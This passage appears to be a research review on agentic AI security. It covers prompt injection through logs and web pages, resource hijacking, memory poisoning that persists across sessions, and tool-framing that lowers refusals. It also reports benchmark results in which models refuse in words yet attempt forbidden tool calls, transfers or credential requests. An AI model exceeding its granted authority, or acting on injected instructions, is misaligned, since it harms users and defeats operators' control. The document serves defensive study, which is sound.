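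Ordinary access controls check accounts. In *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, Jie Li (2026) uses shared research supercomputers to show why that is not enough. Li counts an agent as hijacked if something it reads while working diverts it from what the user asked for, even though the account and tool settings allow every step it takes.

Suppose a researcher belongs to projects A and B and asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. The agent reads the job's log, which contains an attacker's instructions, and then opens files from project B. The researcher may read those files, so the operating system records authorised access, and the attacker does not need to steal a password or obtain administrator access.

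The usual controls miss this because they have no record of the task. A login system verifies who the user is, file permissions determine what the account can open, and the scheduler records how much computing time the account has used. Even a control on outgoing traffic may not help, because the agent can disclose data in an ordinary request to the company that hosts its language model.

The study is a position paper with no measurements, so it does not establish how often this happens. Li's contribution is to define hijacking as a case where the agent stays within its file permissions but exceeds the limits of its task. Bypassing those permissions to reach project B would instead be a conventional security failure.

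One remedy is to give an agent narrower permissions for each task. *Access Control for Agentic AI* recommends permissions that describe the effects a task may have instead of the tools the agent may open. In the example, the researcher could give the agent an account that can read only project A. This works well when someone can predict what a task will need, but debugging is awkward because part of the job is finding out which files matter.

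An attacker can also benefit from a credential without seeing it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this resource hijacking in *Beyond Direct Access*. An agent might refuse to reveal the key to a paid service but use it to run the attacker's requests. It might also refuse to give an outsider access to a company's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, but still train the outsider's model on them.

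Researchers built 900 attack prompts covering computing power, credentials, budgets, private knowledge, official identities and communication channels. They ran them on four models in OpenClaw, a framework for running agents, with simulated resources. Prompts asking the agent to hand over a resource or the means to control it succeeded 3.4–7.6% of the time, while prompts asking it to use the same resource for the attacker's purpose succeeded 70.0–89.6% of the time. The researchers also tried this on agents they had deployed themselves. In a workplace group chat, one agent used its owner's processors to adapt a model for someone who had no permission to use them.

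This contrast fits the category-error argument well. The models mostly withheld keys, and a leaked key is visible in the output, whereas a training job looks the same whoever benefits. But the models also had little information for judging requests, because OpenClaw passed each one along as written, without a verified identity for the person asking. A human employee might have run some of the same jobs. Failed attacks did not always show good judgement, either. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, 83.3% of the failed attacks failed because the agent never got round to using the resource.

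Zeng and colleagues then compared defences using one of the models. Adding a written policy to the agent's standing instructions reduced the attack success rate from 84.1% to 57.1%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 90.4% to 64.6%. In their own defence, ResGate, a language model reads the user's request and describes which resource the request would use and how, and ordinary code checks this description against a fixed list of permissions and the requester's verified identity. ResGate reduced the attack success rate to 23.6%, while success on legitimate tasks fell only slightly, to 89.3%.

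Attacks on private knowledge still succeeded 58.7% of the time against ResGate. In these tests, the list allowed anonymous requesters only to read a resource's status, and the code would have blocked anything else. The attacks that got past ResGate must therefore have done so because the language model described them wrongly. ResGate also checks only the user's initial request, so it would miss instructions that the agent reads later in a document.

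### Writing authority down

ResGate's list covers broad types of resource and operation. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) offers a more detailed way to specify what an agent is authorised to do. It is meant for agents that look for security weaknesses in a client's website. Such an agent has to probe systems aggressively, so training it to refuse dangerous actions would make it useless. But the same probe that helps the client would be an attack if it were aimed at anyone else.

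Their worked case is a short engagement brief. The agent may test all subdomains of example.com, using only GET and HEAD requests, which fetch web pages or information about them. It may not touch local files or start programs. It may make at most 10,000 requests and may report only to the operator's dashboard. The researchers turn this into a contract:

$$C = \langle S, E_{\text{allow}}, E_{\text{forbid}}, B, D, \mathrm{Res}, \mathrm{cost}, \mathrm{flows} \rangle.$$

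| Term | What it specifies | In the engagement |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ (scope) | Permitted targets | Approved addresses under example.com |
| $E_{\text{allow}}$, $E_{\text{forbid}}$ | Permitted and prohibited kinds of effect | GET and HEAD allowed; file access and new programs forbidden |
| $B$ (budget) | A limit for each resource | 10,000 requests |
| $D$ (disclosure) | Which data may go to which destination | Vulnerability reports to the dashboard |
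| $\mathrm{Res}$, $\mathrm{cost}$, $\mathrm{flows}$ | The resources to count, what each event uses, and what data it sends where | One unit per request |

An event is a tuple $e = \langle \sigma, p, t, i \rangle$, which gives the kind of effect, its parameters, the time and the agent responsible. A runtime monitor admits the event after a trace $\tau = e_1, \ldots, e_n$ only if it passes five checks:

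1. Its target is in $S$.
2. $E_{\text{allow}}$ includes the effect.
3. $E_{\text{forbid}}$ does not include it.
4. It fits the remaining budget, so that for every resource $r$ in $\mathrm{Res}$,

$$\mathrm{cost}_r(e) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{cost}_r(e_j) \leq B(r).$$

5. For every pair $(c, s)$ in $\mathrm{flows}(e)$, meaning data of class $c$ going to destination $s$, the disclosure policy $D(c, s)$ permits it.

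A trace satisfies the contract, written $\tau \models C$, if every event in it passes these checks given the events before it.

Suppose the agent fetches a page from api.example.com and the server redirects it to a page on example-corp.com. The monitor allows the first request because its target is in scope, but blocks the second because the new address belongs to a different domain. It also blocks a POST request to the client's own login page, since the contract allows only GET and HEAD. If hidden text on a page leads the agent to try to send its findings to an outside website, the monitor blocks that request too, without needing to determine why the agent made it.

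The main theorem says that this works whatever the agent does. Let $P$ be any finite sequence of events that the agent proposes, and let $\mathrm{Run}_C(P)$ be the events that the monitor lets through. Then

$$\mathrm{Run}_C(P) \models C.$$

The proof is by induction. An empty trace satisfies the contract. At each step, the monitor either blocks the event, leaving the trace unchanged, or adds an event that has passed all five checks. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

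The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so its practical value depends on the assumptions. The monitor has to detect every relevant effect before it happens and describe it correctly. The contract also has to match what the operator meant, because the monitor will enforce it even if it lists the wrong website.

In Alice's case, whether the monitor blocks the leak can depend on how the contract describes the task. A contract for summarising her email could put only her mailbox in scope, and the monitor would then block the request to the stranger's website. If she had asked the assistant to open any links in the email, the website would be in scope and the contract would allow the assistant to fetch a page from it. In the paper's basic version, a network event records the destination and the type of request but not the rest of the web address, which contains the account number.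 Only the disclosure check could then stop the leak, and only if the software that produces $\mathrm{flows}(e)$ had labelled the request as carrying her account number.

Resource hijacking is similarly difficult to handle because the event identifies the agent but not the person it is working for. A contract can limit how many hours of computing an agent uses, but a job for the owner and a job for an outsider could produce the same event. A designer could add the requester's identity as a parameter, but would then need a trustworthy way to verify it.

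### What users leave unsaid

The security-testing brief is ambiguous even though professionals wrote it. David and colleagues ask whether the brief covers a subdomain that points to another company's servers, or to a private address inside the client's network. If a page needs scripts from elsewhere to load properly, someone also has to decide whether the agent may fetch them. The contract needs an answer to each of these questions before the monitor can run.

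Most users do not specify every action they authorise. When Alice asks an assistant to summarise an email, she does not say whether it may open an attachment, mark the message as read or look up the sender. She could probably answer any of these questions if asked, but she would not think to list them all in advance, and doing so could take as much effort as reading the email herself.

Li raises a version of this problem for scientific work, where users often do not know what a task involves until they are partway through. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* lists how to specify authority as an open problem, including how much a system can infer and how much a user must declare. Some formal definitions of agent security avoid this question by assuming a predicate that already identifies which actions are harmless.

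The contracts in AuthorizationBench are incomplete too, since each lists only the unauthorised actions its designers thought of. Agents took a listed action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, mostly with no attacker involved. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may also have overstepped in ways the benchmark did not count.

An agent can fill some of the gaps by asking the user. In the same experiments, agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of runs where they did not. The association held after the researchers adjusted for the model, the software running it, the reasoning effort and the type of task. Asking may not have caused the difference, because the agents chose when to ask and may have asked more often when the boundary was easier to notice. The simulated user also replied whenever an agent asked and refused every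 proposal that went too far, whereas a real user may be asleep, change their mind or start approving requests without reading them.

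## How state, sequence and persistence create harm

A judge who knows exactly what Alice authorised can still misjudge a tool call, because the harm may depend on what the call changes, what the agent did earlier and what remains afterwards. The text threat model has no variable for any of these, since it includes only a prompt $x$, a response $y = f(x)$ and a verdict $J(x, y)$.

### Side effects

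A side effect is a change that a tool call makes to the environment state ($d' \neq d$ in the notation of Costa and colleagues).

Suppose a man asks an assistant to tidy his calendar and it replies "Done". In one run it removed two duplicate entries, and in another it removed every meeting in June. The prompt and the reply are the same in both runs, so $J$ must return the same verdict. This happens because $f$ returns a text but no datastore.

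Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting models to tools, sets out four basic labels that developers can use to describe a tool's side effects. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes destroy anything, whether it is safe to repeat a call, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. The labels are only hints, since a tool labelled read-only can still delete files.

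A tool can also change after someone has approved it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reports tests of such changes. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when the program checked a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the tool's description before each call. This check detects a changed tool only if the description changes too. The same tool name and arguments can run different code on different days, so the text of a call does not determine its effect.

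### Irreversibility

Some side effects are easy to undo. *POLAR* (2026) notes that in classical planning, a branch of AI that finds sequences of actions, an action is reversible if some later sequence restores the initial state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses a looser standard for agents, under which an action is irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensating would take too many resources.

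Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent or its user must already have the power to write it back, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The last requirement rules out undoing a disclosure. Deleting a public post does not make its readers forget it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of compensating for a mistaken message by sending another to cancel it, but the recipient would still have read the first one.

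Even a backup may not be enough to undo an agent's action cleanly. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, sometimes let another person edit it afterwards, and then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring a saved copy of the file brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits overlapped, the merge left the conflict for someone to resolve.

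A tool's reversibility is also hard to judge in advance. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools on a five-level scale and put 115 in the least recoverable class. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. Some differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change or who could reverse it.

In the text threat model, the judge $J$ can wait for $f$ to finish before giving a verdict, but this doesn't work for irreversible actions. If an agent has already wired money abroad, a correct verdict may come too late to get it back. The judge therefore has to assess a proposed call before the program runs it, without knowing the result.

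### Results that return to the model

An agent's actions also affect what it reads next, because each result joins the message history. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, note that some agents also evaluate their own output, which feeds back into their reasoning. If $h_i$ is the message history after $i$ tool calls, $c_{i+1}$ the next call and $o_{i+1}$ its result, then

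$$h_{i+1} = h_i \cdot c_{i+1} \cdot o_{i+1},$$

where the dot means "followed by".

Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a table at a restaurant. The assistant searches for the restaurant, opens a page and calls the phone number it finds there. If the number is wrong, the booking will fail even if every later step is sensible. The person never typed the number, and the assistant read it only because its first search led to that page.

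In the text threat model, the attacker chooses all of $x$, even in a jailbreak over several turns. But after the first step, an agent's input depends on both its own earlier outputs and the environment, so no single person chooses it.

A common flaw in agents is that tool results return to the model as if they were authoritative, although their sources deserve the least trust. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* calls this "principal trust inversion" and attributes every tool-use attack it covers to this flaw. That seems too strong, because those attacks include agents breaking into other people's systems, which an agent may do because its user asked.

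### Harmless calls that are harmful together

Composition is harm from a sequence of calls that would each be acceptable alone. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email. Each step is routine, but together they may leak data.

To see exactly what a judge needs, suppose a company's assistant may read the customer list and may send mail to outsiders, but may not send them the list. Two calls are enough:

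- $r$ reads the customer list into a file called report.csv.
- $m$ emails report.csv to a supplier.

| Calls in the run | What happens | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $r$ | The assistant counts the customers for a manager | Allow |
| $m$ | The file already holds an order form, which the supplier receives | Allow |
| $r$, then $m$ | The supplier receives the customer list | Forbid |

Let $g$ be any rule that examines one call at a time and keeps no record of earlier ones. Allowing the manager's count requires $g(r) = \text{allow}$, and allowing the order form requires $g(m) = \text{allow}$. The rule then also allows both calls in the same run, which leaks the list. It can stop the leak only by blocking one of the legitimate runs. This holds however sophisticated $g$ is, even if it is a language model.

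A rule over traces needs to track only one fact, which here is whether the file has been read. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a two-state machine that prohibits sending after a file has been read. For the customer list, the machine starts in the state "not read" and allows both calls. After $r$ it moves to the state "read", where it blocks $m$. It therefore allows the first two runs and stops the third just before the email goes out.

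A rule without memory could instead check report.csv for customer names before the assistant sends it. That would work here, but the rule would then depend on the environment state as well as the call. It might also miss the list if the assistant had translated or encoded it.

Schneider's machine would also block an assistant that reads the customer list and then emails an unrelated file, which is too strict. A rule could distinguish an unrelated file from one derived from the customer list if the trace also recorded where each argument of a tool call came from, as *Agent-Sentry* (2026) does.

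Kaptein and colleagues generalise this into a policy function. The function takes the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed next step and a record shared between agents, and returns the probability of a violation. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the earlier steps. The shared record matters when, for example, two agents at a bank work on opposite sides of an information barrier and neither agent's trace shows the breach. The paper has no experiments, but it shows that a monitor can check all the example policies by keeping a few running values, such as whether a person has given approval, instead of rereading the whole trace each time.

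Sometimes a missing step causes the harm. In an example from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a tool call is acceptable only if the agent has already called an authentication tool. A rule can also require a later step, such as a receipt after every refund. No individual call breaks that kind of rule, so there is no call to block. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, treat such an obligation as pending until the session ends, because the agent could still meet it.

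Some evidence suggests that tracking earlier calls helps in practice. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo and a customer-service benchmark. They compared a rule that requires approval for any call that changes something with a guard that also treats outgoing calls more strictly once the agent has read data. Of the 29 successful attacks they could trace to a particular action, the rule would have paused 18 and the guard all 29. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the rule.

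All 11 additional cases depended on treating a web visit as a possible way to send data out, as it is when the address contains Alice's account number. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the advantage disappeared. Nobody reran the agents, so the result shows which actions the guard would have paused but not how much harm it would have prevented. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites an attack that combined individually harmless calls into harmful sequences more than 90% of the time. Its own tests score each call separately, so they do not cover such sequences.

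### Effects that outlast the session

Persistence means that an effect survives the session in which it began. One route is through the notes that many assistants keep about their users and read at the start of later conversations. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, identify a second route, scheduled tasks that start an agent without a new request. Ordinary files can also carry an effect into later sessions if the agent rereads them.

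An assistant misreads an email in March and saves a note that its user has moved house. When she orders a chair in June, it goes to the wrong address. Her request was clear and the assistant followed its notes correctly, so a judge who saw only the June session would find no error.

An attacker can exploit the same delay. *A Systematic Survey* describes a hypothetical customer-service agent that stores a false rule about refunds after reading a customer's document, then applies it six weeks later and pays out $2,000. The logs of the two sessions show a routine enquiry and a routine refund. In the attacks that *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) studies, a stored instruction can stay inactive through many ordinary sessions until the user mentions something sensitive. *PerMIT* (2026) concludes that defences that examine one turn at a time are insufficient.

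In the text threat model, the system is a fixed function $f$, so a benchmark can send it prompts in any order without one prompt changing the answer to the next. An agent with memory $m_i$ in session $i$ behaves more like $y_i = f(x_i, m_i)$, where $m_i$ depends on everything the agent stored before. An attack may therefore succeed in a session where the input $x_i$ is harmless.

### What researchers have studied

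The April 2026 survey also measured how much attention researchers give to lasting attacks. It sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they concern and by the time between planting an attack and the resulting harm. A paper could count in several categories, so there were 144 assignments in total.

| Layer | What it covers | One model call | One session | Across sessions | In the weights, or gradual drift |
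|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | The trained model | 13 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 2. Cognitive | Planning and reasoning | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Memory | Stored and retrieved information | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 4. Tool execution | Tool calls and their results | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 5. Coordination | Communication between agents | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 6. Ecosystem | Software and models installed beforehand | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
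| 7. Governance | Logging and accountability | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The survey put a paper in the "across sessions" column only if it explicitly involved writing something to memory that took effect in a later session. The last column covers attacks hidden in a model's weights or training data, and behaviour that drifts with no single cause. The survey's main finding is that only 9 of the 144 assignments (6.3%) fall in the last two columns of layers 5 to 7.

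This figure measures research attention, not how often attacks happen, and the papers include defences, benchmarks and other surveys. It also does not show that researchers especially neglect the combination of high layers and long durations. Layers 5 to 7 have 38 assignments and the last two columns have 39. If layer and duration were unrelated, we would expect about 10 assignments where they overlap ($38 \times 39 / 144$), close to what the survey found.

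One person did all the coding and assigned ambiguous papers to the lower layer and the shorter duration, which would tend to reduce the count. But 26 recent preprints qualified because they addressed sparsely covered areas, which would tend to raise it. Randomly dropping papers or changing their assignments kept the share between about 4.8% and 8.3%, but this would not reveal a consistent bias in the coder's judgement. The survey also calls the threats in this corner the most severe, but the counts cannot show this because the coding recorded only layer and duration.

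Another of its findings, that none of the ten benchmarks it examined tested attacks that last beyond a session, is already out of date. *Trojan Hippo Bench* appeared in May 2026, and *MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark of corrupted memory, followed in July. In October, Xu, Wang and colleagues released CarryoverBench, which has 101 attack tasks and separately scores whether an attack was planted and whether it later took effect.

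### Is a tool call just text?

Letting $y$ be the tool call was not enough to repair the text threat model in Alice's case. Someone could still defend the model by arguing that $y$ should include everything the agent wrote and read, since tool results are also text by the time the agent reads them. On this view, the formula $J(x, y) = 1$ can stay the same, and researchers only need to expand $y$ and train a better judge.

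This has worked fairly well. *BraveGuard* (Feng, Du et al., 2026) trained language models to classify complete agent runs, written out as text, as safe or unsafe. On runs by an agent using GPT-5.5, existing guard models averaged 38.79% accuracy and the newly trained ones 82.38%. The reported scores imply that about 74% of the runs were unsafe, so a guard that called every run unsafe would have scored about 74%, not far below the newly trained guards. The existing guards scored lower than that mainly because they missed most of the unsafe runs.

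*BraveGuard* shows that a text classifier can judge actions, but its input includes far more than a prompt and a response. It also covers the user's request, the agent's actions, what the agent observed and how the environment changed. We can find out how much of this a judge needs as we did for authority, by looking for pairs of cases that differ in only one respect but require different verdicts.

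In the customer list example, the judge needs the trace because the call $m$ is the same whether report.csv holds an order form or the customer list. Only the earlier call $r$ shows which one it holds.

A judge may need the environment state as well as the whole trace. Suppose an assistant emails a confidential plan to a project group's address. On Monday the group contains only employees, and on Tuesday someone adds a contractor. The assistant could produce exactly the same trace on both days, so the judge also needs to know who was in the group. If the tools behave predictably, the judge could work out the final state from the trace, but only if it also had the initial state.

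The remaining requirement is the authority granted, which the trace and state may not show unless they include what people said. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested a guard that checks an agent's calls against a company's rules and database but cannot see the conversation with the customer. The guard cannot enforce rules that someone breaks only in conversation. For example, it cannot distinguish a refund approved to resolve a complaint from the same refund requested by a customer who wants to keep the item as well.

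A judge that can decide all these cases therefore has to compute something like

$$J(\tau, c, d, A),$$

where $\tau$ is the trace so far, $c$ the proposed call, $d$ the current environment state and $A$ the authority granted. For attacks that persist, $\tau$ has to reach back into earlier sessions, or $d$ has to record who wrote each item in memory. To prevent irreversible harm, the judge must also reach its verdict before the program runs $c$.

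The defence succeeds in the sense that we could write all four inputs as text and call the result $y$, but only because almost anything can be written as text, including a bank's ledger. The resulting threat model no longer describes text generation, because the attacker need not choose the prompt and the model writes only part of $y$. Tools and other people supply the rest.

The repaired model also needs more trusted components. A judge can tell what a chatbot said from its reply alone, but a line in an agent's transcript saying that a file is safely backed up could come from the attacker. The judge therefore needs a record of the environment state and the user's permissions that the attacker cannot alter, and the threat model has to specify who keeps it.

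## Experiments that measure words and actions separately

Even if the text threat model leaves out authority, state and history, testers could still rely on an agent's replies if those replies usually indicated what it would do. In 2026, several research groups measured how well replies indicate actions by giving models harmful requests and tools, then scoring the models' text separately from their tool calls.

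### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

*Mind the GAP*, released in February 2026, tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, as assistants in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and infrastructure. Each assistant had four or five simulated tools and a set of invented records. The researchers asked for data the user had no right to see, sometimes plainly and sometimes under a pretext such as a false emergency. They used three system prompts: a neutral one, one that told the model to check authorisation before calling a tool, and one that encouraged it to use tools freely. Including repeats and some legitimate requests as controls, the experiment produced 17,420 scored runs.

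For a run $x$, let $F(x)$ be the set of forbidden tool calls the model attempted. Let $\text{refusal}(x)$ mean that its final reply contains a refusal, and $\text{pii}(x)$ that the reply reveals planted personal data. The benchmark's main measure is

$$\text{GAP}(x) = \text{refusal}(x) \land \neg\,\text{pii}(x) \land \big(F(x) \neq \emptyset\big).$$

A gap case is a run where the reply looks safe but the trace contains a forbidden call. Under the safety-reinforced prompt, there were 219 gap cases, about 5% of the runs with harmful requests. Every model produced some, and almost half came from the legal assistant.

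The rate is higher among runs in which the model refused. Under the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 gave a safe-looking refusal 266 times and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those runs (79.3%). Claude did so in 7.2% of the runs in which it refused. Under the safety-reinforced prompt, the rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2.

In most of the failures, the model made a forbidden call and then repeated private data in the reply, so a test of the reply alone would have caught them. This happened in 1–33% of runs under the safety-reinforced prompt, depending on the model.

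The gap cases are also harder to interpret than they seem, because the model writes its final reply after the tool calls. A model might query a database, find private records and then decline to pass them on. The query would still be a violation in a real company, but the model's refusal to share the records would not contradict its earlier action.

A bigger problem is that the software blocked forbidden calls in a third of the runs. A model that tried a call, was denied and told the user it could not help would count as a gap case, even though its reply was accurate. The published rates imply roughly 1,000 gap cases across the three system prompts. Only 511 came from the two thirds of runs without blocking, so the runs with blocking produced nearly half.

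The researchers also found that blocking did not detectably reduce the share of runs with a forbidden attempt. This was almost inevitable, because a model got no sign of the blocking until the software denied a call, and that call already counted as an attempt.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), a study of web retrieval, handles the timing better. It tested seven open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on 296 harmful requests adapted from HarmBench. Each request came with the address of a relevant web page and a tool that could fetch it. The researchers looked for refusals in the same turn as the tool call, before the model had seen the page, and found one alongside 33.6% of the calls that models made on harmful requests. Models changing their response after reading the data therefore cannot explain every contradiction. But the tool could only read pages,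 and fetching a page is not necessarily harmful, since a content moderator might need to do it.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a model was attempting to act. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user told Gemma 3 27B to play a general counsel and retrieve a restricted legal file. The model declined, offered to demonstrate how it would use the tool, and wrote that it had only simulated the call. But it had produced a valid call requesting privileged material. The call may have been an illustration, but a program that runs every valid tool call would have run it.

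### The same request with and without tools

Another approach is to give a model the same request in a chat and in a setting with tools. Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. The prompts come in matched sets of three, in which one is a chat prompt with no tools, one offers tools and uses ordinary wording, and one offers tools and pressures the model to comply. They tested five open models and scored the tool calls with 20 fixed checks written in ordinary code.

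Their main measure is conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call once tools are available. If $R$ is the set of harmful requests a model refuses in chat and $U_m$ is the set for which it makes an unsafe call in tool setting $m$, then

$$\Delta_m = \frac{|R \cap U_m|}{|R|}.$$

Suppose a model receives ten harmful requests and refuses eight of them in chat. When given tools, it makes unsafe calls on three of the ten, including two that it had refused in chat. Its conditioned divergence is $2/8 = 25\%$. The third unsafe call does not count because the model had not refused that request in chat.

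The results for ordinary wording were as follows. We can calculate the last column from the other three.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all harmful requests | Conditioned divergence | Unsafe call, requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% | 24% |
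| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 14% |

Conditioned divergence ranged from about 10% to 52%. Pressure raised it to 65.7% for Qwen but made little difference for most other models. A safety-reinforced system prompt reduced it for every model, to 3% for Gemma but only to 39% for Qwen.

Every model made unsafe calls less often on the requests it had refused in chat, so a chat refusal has some predictive value. Chat refusal rates are a poor basis for comparing models, though. Qwen and Llama refused about the same share of requests, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high.

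Some of this divergence may have little to do with safety. One chat prompt was a request to retrieve a student's academic history and email it. Llama answered that it couldn't fulfil the request, which was literally true because it had no tools, and the researchers counted this as a refusal. Their benign prompts do not show how often this happened, since the published example is a request to explain asthma guidelines, which a chatbot can do without tools.

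The wording also differed between settings, since only the tool prompts named particular tools. Even in chat, a model might refuse a request but accept a reworded version, and the experiment has no comparison between chat wordings to show how often this happens. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the tools and the wording together.

Rewording a harmful request can make models much less likely to refuse it. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), used 1,040 pairs of prompts that stated the same harmful aim either directly or as a series of tool operations. Stating the aim as tool operations reduced refusals from 85.2% to 45.0% for GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models often failed to refuse requests involving fraud or discrimination, but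 still mostly refused to produce hate speech. That fits the category-error argument, since the harm of hate speech is in the text itself. However, the study measured refusals, not whether models completed the harmful actions.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, came closest to separating the effect of tools from the effect of wording. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, left the text of each request unchanged and added the features of an agent in stages. The refusal rates for two of their eight open models show the range of results:

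| Setting | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Agent-style system prompt, no tools | 96.3% | 94.0% |
| Tools visible, but told to answer in prose | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Tools visible and told to act | 9.6% | 78.0% |

Telling the models that they were agents made little difference to how often they refused. Showing them the tools reduced refusals in all eight models, even with an instruction to answer in prose. Between the first setting and the last, refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points, and 35–88% of the drop, depending on the model, had occurred by the setting where the tools became visible. The system prompt in that setting also included an instruction to make tool calls. When the researchers removed that instruction, the share fell to 23–62%.

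This is fairly good evidence that the presence of tools matters in itself. However, the two refusal rates do not measure quite the same thing, because a language model judged the chat replies while a program searched the tool runs for particular calls.

Models can also break rules when nobody is trying to make them. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger payments. In one example, a user asked for a $2,000 transfer and described it as an internal correction. Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B each received prompts like this with and without tools. Without tools, Llama never broke the policy in its text. With a transfer tool, it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 85% of runs with ambiguous wording and 63% of runs with no added difficulty.

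The paper's abstract reports that both models complied perfectly in text, but its results show that Mistral gave advice that broke the policy in up to 18% of cases, depending on the type of prompt. On prompts that required arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs when the software blocked such transfers, but completed one in only 41% when the software allowed them. The researchers attribute the difference to blocked or failed transfers, but the lower figure comes from the runs without blocking, so the result is hard to interpret.

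### Models that seldom call tools

In *Mind the GAP*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs under the neutral prompt, compared with 21–33% for the other five models. But Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of runs, and these runs count as avoiding forbidden calls. Among runs with at least one call, it avoided forbidden calls in 24%, compared with 11–15% for the other models.

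The researchers interpret Claude's lead as mostly tool avoidance, which may be too harsh. When a user asks for forbidden data, the right response is often not to use the tools, and looking only at runs with a tool call excludes those cases. To tell restraint from a general reluctance to use tools, we also need to know how often a model uses them for legitimate work.

In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. Its low conditioned divergence is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, since it seems to call tools less often in general.

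The models that Nawal and colleagues tested were more selective. They fetched a page 95–100% of the time when asked to summarize it, but 7.8–89.9% of the time when asked to use the same page to help with something harmful.

Mistral-7B had the lowest rate, but it was not the safest model. On another 59.5% of the harmful requests, it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge without fetching anything, which brought its total rate of harmful answers to 67.2%. A test that checked only tool calls would have missed most of these answers, so tests need to check the replies as well.

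### What the checks count as unsafe

Fixed checks are consistent and inexpensive to run, but they sometimes rely on crude signs of harm. Some of Gupta and colleagues' 20 checks look for a clear violation, such as a request for protected health information. Others look for words such as "bypass" in a tool call, or for a missing approval ticket. A model could trigger the keyword check by copying the user's phrasing into a search box. In a real hospital or bank, the server might reject a call without an approval ticket, so the call would have no effect.

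The checks flagged only 1.4–3.4% of runs with benign requests. This is reassuring about ordinary work, but it doesn't show how accurate the keyword checks are on harmful requests, because benign requests seldom contain suspicious words.

In *Mind the GAP*, the rules for most of the assistants are blunter and forbid any call to a tool that reads sensitive data. These rules flagged 3.8% of the legitimate control runs overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek's. In one flagged run, DeepSeek had already retrieved the setting it needed but then requested the entire configuration. That seems like a real case of exceeding its authority, even though the user's request was harmless.

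The tools in these experiments were also simulated. Gupta and colleagues never ran the calls, and the tools in *Mind the GAP* returned data without checking who requested it. In one run, Claude recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it, reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, and requested four production credentials. Relying on access controls could be reasonable in a company with good ones but would be reckless elsewhere. The results therefore measure how often models attempt forbidden actions, many of which a real system might stop.

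### The refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also tried to find out why refusals fail to carry over. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for harmful chat prompts and subtracted the average for benign ones:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}.$$

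The refusal signal for a prompt is how far the model's activations extend along $\hat{r}$, a direction associated with refusal. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were available.

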